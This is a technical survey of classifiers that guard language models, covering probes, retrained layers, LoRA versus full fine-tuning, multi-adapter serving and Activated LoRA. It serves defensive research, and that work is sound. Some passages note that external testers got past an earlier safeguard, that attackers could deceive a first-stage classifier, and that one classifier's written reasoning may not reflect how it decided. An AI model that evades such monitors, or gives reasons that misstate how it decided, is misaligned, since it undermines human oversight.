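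The team set the learning rate in inverse proportion to the number of retrained layers, so retraining a tenth of the layers meant using ten times the rate for retraining all of them. In early experiments on smaller datasets, this rule gave rates close to those with the best test results. The best rate depended strongly on the number of retrained layers, but less so with small batches, so they used batches of only 32 prompts.

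For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues trained four smaller models from the same family on the same data. Running these takes about 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much compute as running the guarded model. About 4,000 of the harmful test prompts were dangerous biology questions, some disguised in ways the training data did not contain. Another 2,500 had drawn harmful responses when external testers tried to get past an earlier Anthropic safeguard. The harmless test prompts included OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, so false alarms were more likely than in ordinary traffic. The team ranked the classifiers by the area under the ROC curve with logarithmically spaced false positive rates.

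| Classifier | Assumed cost, as a share of the guarded model's | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on average activations | 0.1% | below the smallest separate model (0.6%) |
| Probe with a moving average | 0.1% | between the separate models at 2% and 9% |
| Probe after an added instruction | 3% | between the separate models at 2% and 9% |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | about level with the separate model at 25% |
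| 2 to 16 retrained layers | not stated | no clear gain over one layer |

Even with 16 retrained layers, the classifier performed slightly worse than a fully trained copy of the large model, and any gain from extra layers was smaller than the variation between training runs. Extra layers may have added little because a single layer could already use the features it needed. In early experiments, linear probes detected harm well at every depth up to the final layer.

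Late layers may be a poor starting point for other tasks. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) studies probes that estimate how uncertain a language model is. Most layers gave similar results in domain, but the early and final layers did much worse than the middle ones out of distribution. If harm detection followed the same pattern, retraining 16 layers should have helped with unfamiliar disguises, because the retrained part starts from earlier activations, but Cunningham and colleagues found no such benefit.

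On prompts like the training data, the partially retrained classifiers had a much higher loss than fully trained models with equal test performance. Their loss was close to that of much smaller models, which did far worse on the test prompts. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the larger backbone helps the classifier generalise to unfamiliar prompts, a benefit that loss on familiar data can't measure. A developer who chose between classifiers by that loss could have picked a worse one than the partially retrained classifier.

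### How the probes and the two-stage system work

The first probe averages the activations of all tokens before it computes a score, so it has the same weakness on long prompts as the averaging probe in the Gemini tests. The moving-average probe uses the same trained weights but applies them to each token separately, which gives a score sₜ for token t. It then computes

mₜ = 0.5 · sₜ + 0.5 · mₜ₋₁

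starting from zero, and the highest mₜ is the score for the prompt. If three tokens in a row score 1 after a run of zeros, m rises to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, so a single alarming token counts for less than a sustained passage.

The third probe reads the last token of an added instruction about biological harm. The guarded model has to process this instruction, which adds computation and can delay the answer. The retrained layer also uses an instruction, so it has the same drawbacks.

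The compute figures for the retrained layer, the moving-average probe and the averaging probe are all illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the model's architecture confidential. One layer of a large model almost certainly takes much less compute than a separate model a quarter of its size, but the sixfold difference between 4.25% and 25% was not measured.

Cunningham and colleagues also used the cheap classifiers to screen prompts for an expensive one, a fully trained copy of the large model. The cost of such a system is

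total cost = C₁ + f · C₂

where C₁ and C₂ are the costs of the two stages and f is the share of harmless prompts that the first stage passes on. The formula ignores harmful prompts, which the team treats as negligibly rare. C₂ is 100% here, so a total budget of 5% allows the moving-average probe to pass on 4.9% of harmless prompts, while the retrained layer can pass on only 0.75%. With a budget of 10%, the shares are 9.9% and 5.75%. The probe was the best first stage below 5%, and the retrained layer was generally better above that. Both cut the cost more than tenfold without a significant loss in performance.

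At some settings, the two stages together did slightly better than the compute-intensive second stage alone. The stages made different errors, so the first screened out some harmless prompts that the second would have flagged.

Nobody attacked these classifiers directly. The external testers had worked against Claude 3.5 models, without access to the probes or retrained layers. Cunningham and colleagues warn that classifiers built into the guarded model could be weaker than separate classifiers under direct attack, and that an attacker who deceives the first stage avoids the second. They consider testing against direct attacks necessary before deployment. The separate classifiers might also have done better with more training data or with distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's outputs.

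### LoRA and full fine-tuning under equal conditions

Anthropic's study did not include LoRA, and most comparisons of LoRA classifiers with fully fine-tuned ones also change the backbone or the training data. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, an October 2026 preprint by Alderete, Betageri and colleagues at Fiddler AI, removes these differences. The team used two models from the Ettin family, an encoder and a decoder (the text-generating type that chat models use). Both have about 400 million parameters and 28 layers, and they share the same tokenizer and pretraining data.

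Alderete and colleagues trained every classifier for one pass over the same 29,095 prompts from Aegis 2.0. LoRA adapters of rank 16 on all attention and feed-forward matrices had 8.1 million parameters, while full fine-tuning updated all 396 million. Because results vary with the random starting values and the order of the data, they trained most classifiers 15 times. Before any training, they decided to call two methods equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference between them lay within 2 percentage points of zero.

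The first runs used learning rates from earlier research, 0.0002 for LoRA and 0.00002 for full fine-tuning. On the 1,709 in-domain test prompts, the fully fine-tuned encoder reached a balanced accuracy of 84.6% and the LoRA version 82.6%. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 1.2 to 3.0 points, so full fine-tuning was ahead, but its lead could be smaller or larger than 2 points. On the decoder, full fine-tuning led by 2.7 or 2.8 points, depending on whether the classifier had a new head or generated its verdict as a word.

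The team then trained the encoder at six learning rates per method, five times each, and measured balanced accuracy on separate validation data:

| Learning rate, as a multiple of the preset one | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 86.3% | 85.9% |
| 1/4 | 86.9% | 86.8% |
| 1/2 | 86.2% | 86.8% |
| 1 | 83.6% | 86.6% |
| 2.5 | 80.5% | 84.8% |
| 5 | 68.0% | 83.2% |

Both methods did best at a quarter of their preset learning rates, but only LoRA had done much worse at its preset rate. When Alderete and colleagues repeated the main test at the better rates, LoRA scored 84.4% and full fine-tuning 84.1%. The interval for the difference now ran from zero to 0.75 points in LoRA's favour, which met the team's definition of equivalence. LoRA's results also varied less between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points instead of 2.0.

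### An unusually strong update

The preset rate may have been too high for LoRA because LoRA's correction was multiplied by α/√r, or 64/4 = 16. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, advises in its documentation that α is typically twice the rank. Under the usual formula α/r, that gives a factor of 2, the same as in LoRA-Guard.

Thinking Machines worked out that, with Adam, the size of the first changes to the model is proportional to the factor α times the learning rate, so a larger α needs a lower rate. At the preset rate, the product in the Fiddler study was 16 × 0.0002 = 0.0032, eight times the 0.0004 that a factor of 2 would have given. At the rate the search selected, it was 0.0008, only twice that baseline. Much of LoRA's initial deficit may therefore have come from its large updates rather than its low rank.

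A learning rate that suits one method can make another look worse than it is. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary LoRA with nine variants that others had proposed as improvements. Of 64 earlier papers they examined, 46 had presented results at a single fixed learning rate. They searched for a good rate for each method separately, on models of 0.6 to 13 billion parameters, and the best results of all ten methods were within 1–2% of one another. The best rates for two of the methods differed by a factor of ten. The variants start training at points where the loss surface curves more or less sharply, and sharper curvature calls for smaller steps.

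That comparison covered mathematics, common sense, code and following instructions, so it doesn't directly address classification. But the Fiddler search and Anthropic's rule for retrained layers support the same conclusion. LoRA often needs about ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning, and a single retrained layer may need an even larger multiple. Searching for a suitable learning rate is affordable for a small classifier. Alderete and colleagues spent $88.60 on rented graphics cards for their whole project.

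### Why a reason after the verdict helps LoRA

Alderete and colleagues also trained the decoder to write a one-sentence reason after its verdict. Ministral 3, a model with 8 billion parameters, had written a reason for each training prompt after seeing the human label. With reasons in the training data, LoRA's balanced accuracy rose by 4.0 points to 82.7%. Full fine-tuning's rose by 1.3 points to 82.6%, a gain too small for the study to distinguish from chance. At test time the model gives its verdict first, so the reason can't influence it, and the operator can stop the model after the first word.

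The team had expected the opposite, because a whole sentence seems harder for a low-rank adapter to learn than one word. But by the previous section's estimates, the adapter had enough capacity. The reasons contain about a million tokens, or a million bits at one bit per token, and 8.1 million parameters can hold roughly 16 million bits.

To find the source of the gain, the team replaced the reasons with other text:

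| What followed the verdict in training | Balanced accuracy, LoRA decoder |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.7% |
| The same sentence every time | 78.2% |
| The reason for a random other prompt | 80.3% |
| The reason for another prompt with the same label | 81.1% |
| The prompt's own reason | 82.7% |

A longer output did not help by itself. The model learned the fixed sentence within a few hundred steps, after which the sentence contributed almost nothing to the loss. Reasons taken from other prompts stayed unpredictable and kept changing the weights until the end of training, and they produced about half of the gain. The rest required reasons that described the prompt itself. Why this helps an adapter more than full fine-tuning is still unexplained.

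The 4.0-point gain may also be overstated, since Alderete and colleagues did not tune the decoder's learning rates. When they retrained the LoRA version without reasons at half the preset rate, it scored 80.4%. That would reduce the gain to 2.3 points and full fine-tuning's lead in the format without reasons to about 1 point. They did not retrain the version with reasons, which might also have improved at a lower rate.

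### How the trained classifiers failed elsewhere

The choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning mattered much less than the difference between familiar and unfamiliar prompts. The next table compares classifiers at the preset rates with Ministral 3, which was instructed to judge the prompt but not trained for the task. WildJailbreak contains synthetic prompts, about 60% of them in adversarial form, and ToxicChat contains real ones. The first three numeric columns show balanced accuracy.

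| Classifier | Aegis 2.0 (in domain) | WildJailbreak | ToxicChat | Harmless OR-Bench prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder, verdict only, LoRA | 78.7% | 55.7% | 76.8% | 66% |
| Decoder, verdict only, full | 81.3% | 57.7% | 77.8% | 46% |
| Decoder, verdict and reason, LoRA | 82.7% | 69.0% | 84.5% | 29% |
| Decoder, verdict and reason, full | 82.6% | 68.7% | 86.3% | 34% |
| Encoder, LoRA | 82.6% | 63.8% | 79.1% | 38% |
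| Encoder, full | 84.6% | 69.6% | 82.4% | 27% |
| Ministral 3, prompted | 76.8% | 77.7% | 80.2% | 3% |

All the trained classifiers beat Ministral 3 in domain. On WildJailbreak they all did worse, and two were not far above the 50% expected from random guessing. They also flagged 27% to 66% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts. Ministral 3 flagged 3% of these and still caught 95% of the benchmark's harmful prompts.

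A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but not solve the problem. On all three unfamiliar datasets, the classifiers with a head ranked prompts less accurately than Ministral 3, measured by the area under the ROC curve. When the team adjusted the classifiers' thresholds to match Ministral 3's recall on OR-Bench, the classifiers flagged 11 to 33 times as many harmless prompts as Ministral 3 did.

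Ministral 3 has about twenty times as many parameters, and its pretraining data may have included some of the test data, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of training on Aegis. Unsafe prompts also made up 59% of the classifiers' training data, which may have made them too quick to flag. Even so, an operator who had tested only on Aegis would have picked any of the small classifiers over Ministral 3, which did far better on two of the three other datasets.

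Writing the in-domain test prompts entirely in capitals also lowered balanced accuracy by 8 to 23 points, and the classifiers trained on reasons lost the least.

### How full fine-tuning can distort features

Part of the failure on unfamiliar data may come from how training changes the backbone. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) developed this explanation with image classifiers in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, but it applies to any backbone trained together with a new head.

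In a simple example, a backbone turns an input of two numbers into a single feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and a head multiplies that feature by v. The correct answer is always x₁ + x₂, and pretraining has already found the right feature, with b₁ = b₂ = 1. The head starts at v = 0. All the training examples are multiples of (1, 0), so they contain no information about x₂.

If the backbone is frozen, training has to raise v to 1 to classify the training examples correctly. The classifier then also classifies (0, 1) correctly, an input unlike any in the training data.

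In full fine-tuning, b₁ and v change together. With very small steps, training stops at about v = 0.79 and b₁ = 1.27, whose product is 1, so the model again gets the training examples right. But b₂ is still 1, because no training example had a nonzero x₂, so the answer for (0, 1) is now 0.79 instead of 1. Training has changed the feature only for familiar inputs, and the head fits only the changed version. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

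Training the head first avoids the problem. With the backbone frozen, v reaches 1, so the loss is already zero when full fine-tuning begins and no weights change after that. Real features are not perfect, so full fine-tuning still has something to improve, but it needs smaller changes because it starts with a head that already fits the features.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on ten image datasets that differed from the training data. In one, the classifier was trained to recognise bears on pictures of black bears and sloth bears, and then tested on pictures of polar bears and brown bears.

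| Method | Average accuracy in domain | Average accuracy out of distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Head alone | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Head first, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Training only the head beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten unfamiliar datasets, and the two exceptions were close imitations of the training data. Full fine-tuning still did worse when stopped early, even when the team used the unfamiliar data to choose when to stop. On the dataset with the bears, full fine-tuning changed the features of familiar images more than those of unfamiliar ones, as the theory predicts. Training the head before full fine-tuning made both changes about 20 times smaller.

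The advantage of freezing depends on good pretrained features. When Kumar and colleagues used a weaker pretrained model, full fine-tuning could do better even on unfamiliar data.

Later work extends the argument beyond these image models. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) analyses training the head first in language models, including with LoRA. *FACT* (2026) applies the argument to settings where a developer can label only a few selected examples, many of which may be unlike the pretraining data.

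The Fiddler comparison gives little evidence that LoRA avoids distortion. LoRA freezes the pretrained weights but still changes the activations, and both methods trained a randomly initialized head at the same time as the other trainable weights. At the preset learning rates, the fully fine-tuned encoder did better than the LoRA version on all three unfamiliar datasets, though LoRA's poorly chosen rate may explain that. The study didn't test training only the head, or training the head first, so it can't show whether either would have reduced the failures.

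Extensive further training doesn't necessarily ruin a backbone's features for detecting harm. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four pretrained models and applied them unchanged to versions later trained to chat or reason step by step. The direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the area under the ROC curve on XSTest changed by no more than 0.03. Training for chat or reasoning covers many kinds of text, however. In Kumar's theory, features become distorted when the training data cover only part of the range of inputs the model will receive, and safety datasets are closer to that case.

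Freezing the backbone does not guarantee generalisation either. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), several kinds of classifier on frozen activations reached 99% accuracy in domain. On paraphrased data, a linear classifier fell to 83% and a small neural network to 90%. On what the study calls cleaned data, accuracy was 23% to 30%. The study concludes that the classifiers had learned superficial patterns in the prompts. Kumar's theory assumes that the head learns the right rule once it has good features, but these classifiers apparently learned a different one.

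### When tuning the backbone is worth it

A large labelled dataset is one reason to tune the backbone as well as the head. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier image research in which full fine-tuning beat training only a head on all 11 datasets once there were more than about 30 examples per class. That result concerns in-domain accuracy, and it doesn't favour full fine-tuning over LoRA. LoRA did equally well with 29,095 prompts in the Fiddler study, and about as well for Shieldstral, even with roughly 54 million samples.

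A stronger reason to tune the backbone is that it lacks useful features for a language or type of data. *InGuard* (2026) describes a classifier that reads an image generator's internal representation of a picture during generation. Its developers first pretrained a backbone on such representations and then fine-tuned all of it on safety labels. They argue that training only the heads would not have been enough, because pretraining had taught the model about the domain but not about safety. Similarly, if a chat model handles a language poorly, retraining only a few top layers would probably not help much, because the lower layers have already failed to interpret the words.

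The case for freezing is also weaker if no other model uses the backbone. A standalone classifier must make its own pass over the text either way, and a merged LoRA version runs as fast as a fully fine-tuned one. A complete copy of a 400-million-parameter encoder takes up only 0.8 gigabytes. The developer can try both LoRA and full fine-tuning and keep the better one, or spend the effort on other choices, such as which backbone to use. In the Fiddler study, switching from the decoder to the encoder raised the balanced accuracy of full fine-tuning by 3.9 points at the preset rates, while full fine-tuning beat LoRA by at most 2.8 points at those rates.

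An operator can decide case by case whether to tune the backbone. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) describes a system that monitors a safety classifier for changes in its traffic. After most alarms, the system only fits a probe and leaves the classifier unchanged. It fine-tunes the classifier if the probe doesn't pass a check within the available number of labels, which happened in 21 of 100 cases. One fine-tuning run on 480 examples took about six minutes on an A100 graphics card. If the backbone were shared, fine-tuning it would also change the input to every other classifier attached to it.

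## What it costs to run several classifiers on one backbone

Chat services often run several safety classifiers, such as ones for self-harm, fraud, hate speech, privacy and jailbreaks. If the classifiers share a frozen backbone, the operator stores the backbone's weights only once, but may still have to run it once per classifier.

Suppose five classifiers check a 1,000-token exchange with Llama-3.1-8B, which has already processed both the prompt and the response. Another copy of the model would take up 16 gigabytes, and a pass through its 32 layers takes 14 billion operations per token. The table shows what the five classifiers add in each design. The adapters are like LoRA-Guard's, and the side networks are like the ladder networks in the Apple study.

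| Design | Extra weights | Extra passes through the backbone | Extra operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five standalone classifiers with 8 billion parameters | 80 GB | 5 | 70 trillion |
| Five LoRA adapters | 0.14 GB | 5 | 70 trillion |
| One LoRA adapter with five heads | 0.03 GB | 1 | 14 trillion |
| Five ladder side networks | up to 0.5 GB | none | 0.55 trillion |
| Five linear probes | 41 kilobytes | none | 41 million |

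Five LoRA adapters can share one copy of the backbone's weights, but each adapter needs its own pass through all 32 layers. During these passes, the five sets of adapted keys and values take up 0.66 gigabytes, nearly five times as much memory as the adapters.

Side networks and probes remove both kinds of duplication, because all five classifiers can read the activations from the chat model's own pass. One adapter with five heads still needs one extra pass, but the heads share it because they read the same adapted activations. LoRA-Guard works this way, with 15 outputs from one adapter.

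If the operator cannot access the chat model's activations, every shared design needs a separate backbone, which takes 16 gigabytes of memory. The probes then need their own pass through that backbone, which takes 14 trillion operations. One adapter with five heads needs practically the same memory and computation, so freezing the activations no longer saves either when the classifiers run.

Standalone classifiers can also be much smaller than 8 billion parameters. The smallest Qwen3Guard has 0.6 billion, and five models of that size would take up 6 gigabytes and need at most 6 trillion operations. That is less than a tenth of the operations that five LoRA adapters on the large backbone need.

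### How a server handles requests for different adapters

A server with five adapters receives a mix of requests, and it would waste much of the hardware's capacity if it processed them one adapter at a time. Two research systems from 2023, Punica and S-LoRA, showed how to process them together. For a request that needs adapter a, each adapted matrix has to compute

y = Wx + s · BₐAₐx

The frozen matrix W is the same for every request, so the server computes Wx for the whole batch in one large product. It then computes the much smaller products with A and B separately for each adapter. S-LoRA also kept the adapters in main memory and copied only those in use to the graphics card. An operator with a thousand customers, each with its own policy, would store 27 gigabytes of adapters instead of 16 terabytes of complete models.

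These methods are now standard practice. The widely used server program vLLM has adopted many of them, according to *Activated LoRA*, and can mix requests for several adapters in one batch.

Batching helps much less with classifiers than with chat. An H100 graphics card can read roughly 3 terabytes of memory and perform roughly 500 trillion operations per second. At those rates, reading all 16 gigabytes of weights for one new token takes about 5 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes only 0.03. Five adapters that each generate a token in the same batch can share one reading of the weights, so all five tokens take about 5 milliseconds instead of 27. But a classifier that gives a one-word verdict spends nearly all its time processing the exchange. For 1,000 tokens, the arithmetic takes 28 milliseconds per adapter, so five adapters take 140 whether or not the server batches them.

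A server's usual way of avoiding repeated computation doesn't work across adapters either. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (Li, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) explains that vLLM splits the KV cache into blocks and labels each block with a code computed from its tokens, all earlier tokens and the adapter in use. If a new request begins with the same text, the server finds the matching blocks and skips that part of the computation. Two adapters produce different codes for the same text, so neither can reuse the other's blocks. With ordinary LoRA this separation is necessary, because the adapters produce different keys and values.

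### Activated LoRA

IBM Research designed Activated LoRA to make the cache reusable. The adapter stays off while the model reads the exchange and switches on at a short invocation sequence after it, typically three or four tokens that name the task. For the token at position i, the key is

- Wx if i comes before the invocation point
- (W + Δ)x from the invocation point onwards

where Δ is the adapter's correction. Queries and values follow the same rule. In the first layer, all tokens before the invocation point therefore have the same keys and values as in the unadapted model. Since attention runs only backwards, their attention outputs are then the same too, and so are their inputs to the next layer. The argument repeats up to the top of the stack.

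The chat model and every adapter of this type can therefore share the cache for the exchange. A classifier can start from the chat model's cache to check a response. It can also check a prompt first, and the chat model can then reuse the classifier's cache, so the service doesn't process the prompt twice. Only the cache entries from the invocation point onwards are specific to one adapter.

*Activated LoRA* gives the following expressions for N adapters that share T cached tokens, where each adapter adds n tokens of its own:

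| | Activated LoRA | Ordinary LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Operations before the first output token | O(N · T · n) | O(N · (T + n)²) |
| Additional cache | O(N · n) | O(N · (T + n)) |

The products in the first row are for attention, which makes up most of the work only in very long texts. In an exchange of 1,000 tokens, attention scores account for about 2% of the work. Most of the rest is multiplication by the weights, which grows in proportion to the number of tokens processed. With a four-token invocation sequence, ordinary LoRA processes 1,004 tokens per classifier, while Activated LoRA processes only 4. Five classifiers therefore need 70 trillion operations with ordinary LoRA but 0.28 trillion with Activated LoRA, which is less than five ladder networks need.

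Running time falls by less than the 250-fold drop in operations, because the card still has to read the weights. On the card described above, a single classifier would take about 5 milliseconds instead of 28. Activated LoRA also makes batching useful for classifiers again, since five in one batch could share one read of the weights and still take about 5 milliseconds in total, instead of 140.

An activated adapter, like ToRA, is somewhat less flexible than an ordinary one because it has to work with the exchange's unadapted keys and values. An ordinary adapter can change them, so it can mark suspicious passages for later tokens to attend to. The IBM team found that activated adapters sometimes needed a higher rank because of this restriction, though never above 32 in their experiments. An existing LoRA adapter can't simply be switched on late, because the adapter also has to be trained with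 unadapted keys and values.

The study's only safety classifier detects one kind of jailbreak, in which the user tries to manipulate the model socially. The team trained both versions on Granite 3.2 8B at rank 32 and tested them on 3,282 prompts from datasets not used in training.

| | Accuracy | Attacks detected | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activated LoRA | 92.5% | 86.3% | 1.3% |
| Ordinary LoRA | 94.3% | 89.8% | 1.1% |

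Activated LoRA missed a third more attacks, though the IBM team describes the difference as very small. Judging by the accuracy figures, about half of the prompts were attacks, so it missed roughly 57 more. It also raised slightly more false alarms. On seven other tasks with four models each, the median difference between the two methods was zero. Activated LoRA did better on all four models at one of those tasks, sorting hateful Bengali posts by topic. That result is weak evidence because the test set had only 227 posts, and the task doesn't measure whether a model can tell if a post is hateful.

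### Measured speed-ups

Li and colleagues built Activated LoRA into vLLM. Their main change was to omit the adapter from a block's identifying code when the block ends before the invocation point, so the server can reuse the chat model's blocks. In their tests, models with 8, 70 and 123 billion parameters each generated a 256-token answer to a prompt, and an adapter then generated a 16-token assessment of the exchange. The adapters and prompts were random, so the tests measured speed but not accuracy.

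With prompts of about 65,000 tokens, the assessment finished up to 58 times faster than with ordinary LoRA, and its first token appeared more than 100 times faster. The computation before the first token was at most 45 times faster. Shorter queues account for the rest of that speedup, since each long LoRA pass delays the requests behind it. With LoRA, queues began to build up at prompts as short as 512 tokens. At 1,024 tokens, 84% of the adapter's input was already in the cache, compared with none of the LoRA adapter's.

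Gains in ordinary chat would be much smaller. In IBM's earlier tests, the adapter step was 2 to 7 times faster with prompts of 250 tokens. That step included generating 16 tokens, which takes about as long with either method, so a classifier that outputs a one-token verdict might gain more.

The chat model's cache must also still be in memory when the classifiers run. When Li and colleagues combined long prompts with a high request rate, the server ran out of memory and overwrote earlier blocks, and the speed-up fell. An operator who wants to check whole conversations therefore has to reserve memory for them or check them promptly.

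### Protect, with one adapter per risk

Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025), who work at FutureAGI, describe the company's commercial system in *Protect*. The system has one rank-8 LoRA adapter each for toxicity, sexism, privacy and prompt injection. All four share one backbone, Google's Gemma-3n-E4B, which can process text, images and audio.

Separate adapters let the team choose a different output format for each risk. They trained four versions of every adapter: one that outputs only a label, one that adds an explanation after the label, one that gives reasoning before the label, and one that outputs all three. The label alone worked best for toxicity and prompt injection in text, while a label followed by an explanation worked best for sexism and privacy. The table gives F1 scores for detecting violations in text. WildGuard is a standalone classifier with 7 billion parameters.

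| Risk | Protect | Gemma-3n, prompted | WildGuard | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 82.7% | 72.3% | 68.7% | 83.4% |
| Sexism | 95.0% | 87.1% | 92.0% | 93.2% |
| Privacy | 74.7% | 65.2% | 57.7% | 66.1% |
| Prompt injection | 96.6% | 90.8% | 87.0% | 79.6% |

Two choices in the study favour Protect. First, the team picked the best version of each adapter using the same test data they used for the comparison. On privacy, where the test set has only 121 violations, the label-only version scored 69.3%, more than 5 points below the version they picked. Second, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro review the labels of all the text data, including the test sets, and it changed 21% of them. Protect was therefore trained and tested on labels that Gemini had reviewed, while the other models had not been trained on them.

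On an H100, Protect took a median of 26 milliseconds per request when limited to two output tokens, compared with 22 for WildGuard and 28 for Llama Guard 4. But each request uses one adapter, so checking a text for all four risks takes four passes.

### LS-Guard, with one adapter per guarded model

An operator may also want different classifiers for different chat models, because the same prompt can draw a harmful answer from one model and a refusal from another. *LS-Guard* (Liang and Liao, 2026, Singapore Management University) trains one adapter shared by all the guarded models and a separate one for each. To collect training data, Liang and Liao sent the same malicious prompts to six chat models from 2023 and 2024 and had three language models vote on whether each response was harmful. In a sample of 100 labels, human reviewers judged 94.5% correct.

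When LS-Guard checks a response from model m, an adapted matrix computes

y = Wx + γ · (common correction) + (1 − γ) · (correction for m)

Both adapters apply their corrections in the same pass, so using two takes hardly more computation than using one. Guarding another model requires storing another adapter but not running another pass, since each response comes from only one model. F1 peaked at a γ of about 0.7, which gives the common adapter more than twice the weight of the specific one.

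All the adapters train together. For every pair of adapters, the loss includes a penalty, ‖(B₁A₁)ᵀ(B₂A₂)‖², which is zero when their corrections are perpendicular. This discourages the specific adapters from duplicating what the common one has learned. A second penalty keeps the common adapter near its starting point so that no single model's data dominates it.

On in-domain data, LS-Guard's F1 was between 87.6% and 97.8%, depending on the guarded model. It beat AegisGuard, the strongest trained rival overall, on five of the six models, but by only 0.3 points on three of them. Leads that small may be due to chance, since LoRA classifiers in the Fiddler study varied by about 0.7 points between identical training runs. LS-Guard's lead was larger on out-of-distribution data, at 1.2 to 4.3 points in nine comparisons on BeaverTails, ToxicChat and WildGuardMix.

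### LR-GUARD, with a second adapter for explanations

*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, from the University of Arizona, describes LR-GUARD, which uses rank-16 adapters on Llama-3.1-8B, each with about 42 million parameters. The second adapter runs only on request. It writes out reasoning that makes the case for the prompt being safe, makes the case for it being unsafe, and compares the two.

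To produce a verdict, the software appends 32 special tokens to the prompt. Eight stand for the safe reading, eight for the unsafe reading and sixteen for the comparison. Their vectors are trainable, and the model processes all of them in one pass instead of generating the reasoning word by word. If an auditor later asks for the reasoning, the second adapter continues from the first adapter's KV cache, so it doesn't have to process the prompt again. It can use the first adapter's keys and values because the two adapters were trained together to work this way.

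The developers measured these times on an H100, with one prompt at a time:

| Output | Time |
|---|---|
| LR-GUARD, verdict only | 70 milliseconds |
| LR-GUARD, verdict and the unsafe phrases | 505 milliseconds |
| LR-GUARD, verdict, phrases and written reasoning | 2.8 seconds |
| The classifier it learned from, with written reasoning | 9.8 seconds |

The paper's headline speed-up of 19.4 times compares the second row with the last. The gain comes from not writing out the reasoning, so a classifier that never reasoned in words would not speed up nearly as much. LR-GUARD was about as accurate as the classifier it learned from, with in-domain F1 scores of 88.0%, 88.9% and 83.7% on three datasets, against 87.2%, 89.1% and 82.3%.

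The written reasoning closely resembles the other classifier's, but it may not accurately describe how LR-GUARD reached its verdict, because the second adapter was trained to reproduce that classifier's text.

### Separate adapters or joint training

One adapter with five heads needs a fifth of the computation of five adapters, but joint training may affect accuracy. It can help if the tasks need similar features. For example, a self-harm classifier with few labelled examples might benefit from features that the adapter learned from a larger dataset on violence.

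Joint training can also make a classifier worse, because the shared adapter receives the sum of the gradients from all five losses, and these may conflict. Suppose two losses have gradients of (1, 0) and (−2, 1) with respect to the same two parameters. The sum is (−1, 1), so a step with a learning rate of 0.1 changes the parameters by (0.1, −0.1). The second loss falls by about 0.3, but the first rises by 0.1. With separate adapters, each adapter would follow the gradient of its own loss, and both losses would fall.

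*Activated LoRA* states that training one LoRA adapter on several tasks is significantly harder than training it on one, but doesn't measure the difference. Liang and Liao provide some evidence about this, because they also trained LS-Guard without its common adapter and without its specific ones. Without the common adapter, which amounts to separate training, F1 averaged 89.8% over the six guarded models. Without the specific adapters, which amounts to joint training of a single adapter, it averaged 90.5%. With both kinds, it averaged 92.7%.

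Most of what the adapters learn is therefore common to all six models, and the adapters specific to each model add about 2 points. However, LS-Guard's six tasks are unusually similar. Each is to detect harmful responses, and only the model that wrote the responses differs. Classifiers for fraud and hate speech have less in common and might gain less from joint training.

*Shieldstral* contains a clearer case of interference. A version trained on public safety datasets scored an F1 of 88.5% on validation data from Aegis 2.0, but only 61.1% on a set of unfamiliar, fine-grained policies. Adding 4.4 million generated examples of fine distinctions raised the score on the unfamiliar policies to 84.4% but lowered the Aegis score to 87.1%. The final Shieldstral, which merges both versions with a general-purpose model, scored 88.0% on Aegis, recovering most of the loss, and 88.7% on the unfamiliar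 policies, higher than either version alone. Merging after separate training may therefore combine some advantages of both approaches.

### Classifiers that read the policy

Adapters and heads need labelled examples for every policy. If a classifier instead takes the policy's text as input, an operator can add a new policy by writing it down.

Shieldstral, with 3 billion parameters, reached an average F1 of 84.9% on text benchmarks. This equals the score of gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that takes a written policy as input and has nearly seven times as many parameters. To test how well classifiers follow an unfamiliar policy, Shieldstral's developers generated pairs of similar texts for 52 narrow categories. In one pair, both texts describe serious harm, but only one matches a question about physical violence; the other describes a kidnapping. A classifier that only recognises harmful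 text would flag both. On this test, Shieldstral's F1 was 91.3% and gpt-oss-safeguard's was 94.1%. The larger model writes out its reasoning first, which helps with new policies but makes it much slower.

This ability came from safety training, as Shieldstral's base model never flagged a violation on the validation version of this test. The developers made the test themselves, using a method similar to the one that produced part of the training data, but with different categories and, for the final test set, different language models.

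A policy reader can still need a separate pass for each policy. Shieldstral's input puts the question before the exchange, so the keys and values of every token in the exchange depend on the question. Five policies therefore require five passes, or about 30 trillion operations for the 1,000-token exchange, twice as many as one LoRA adapter with five heads on the 8-billion-parameter backbone. If the question came last, the model could process the exchange once and reuse the cache for each question. But it would then process the exchange without the question as context, and Shieldstral was not trained that way.

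*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) avoids the repeated passes by using an encoder. The model, from Fastino Labs, has 0.3 billion parameters and reads the names of all tasks and labels together with the text. A special token precedes each label. Because an encoder's tokens attend in both directions, the vector at that token can combine information about the label and the whole text. A small network then turns the vector into a score. One pass can cover the safety of the prompt and the response, 14 categories of harm and 11 types of jailbreak.

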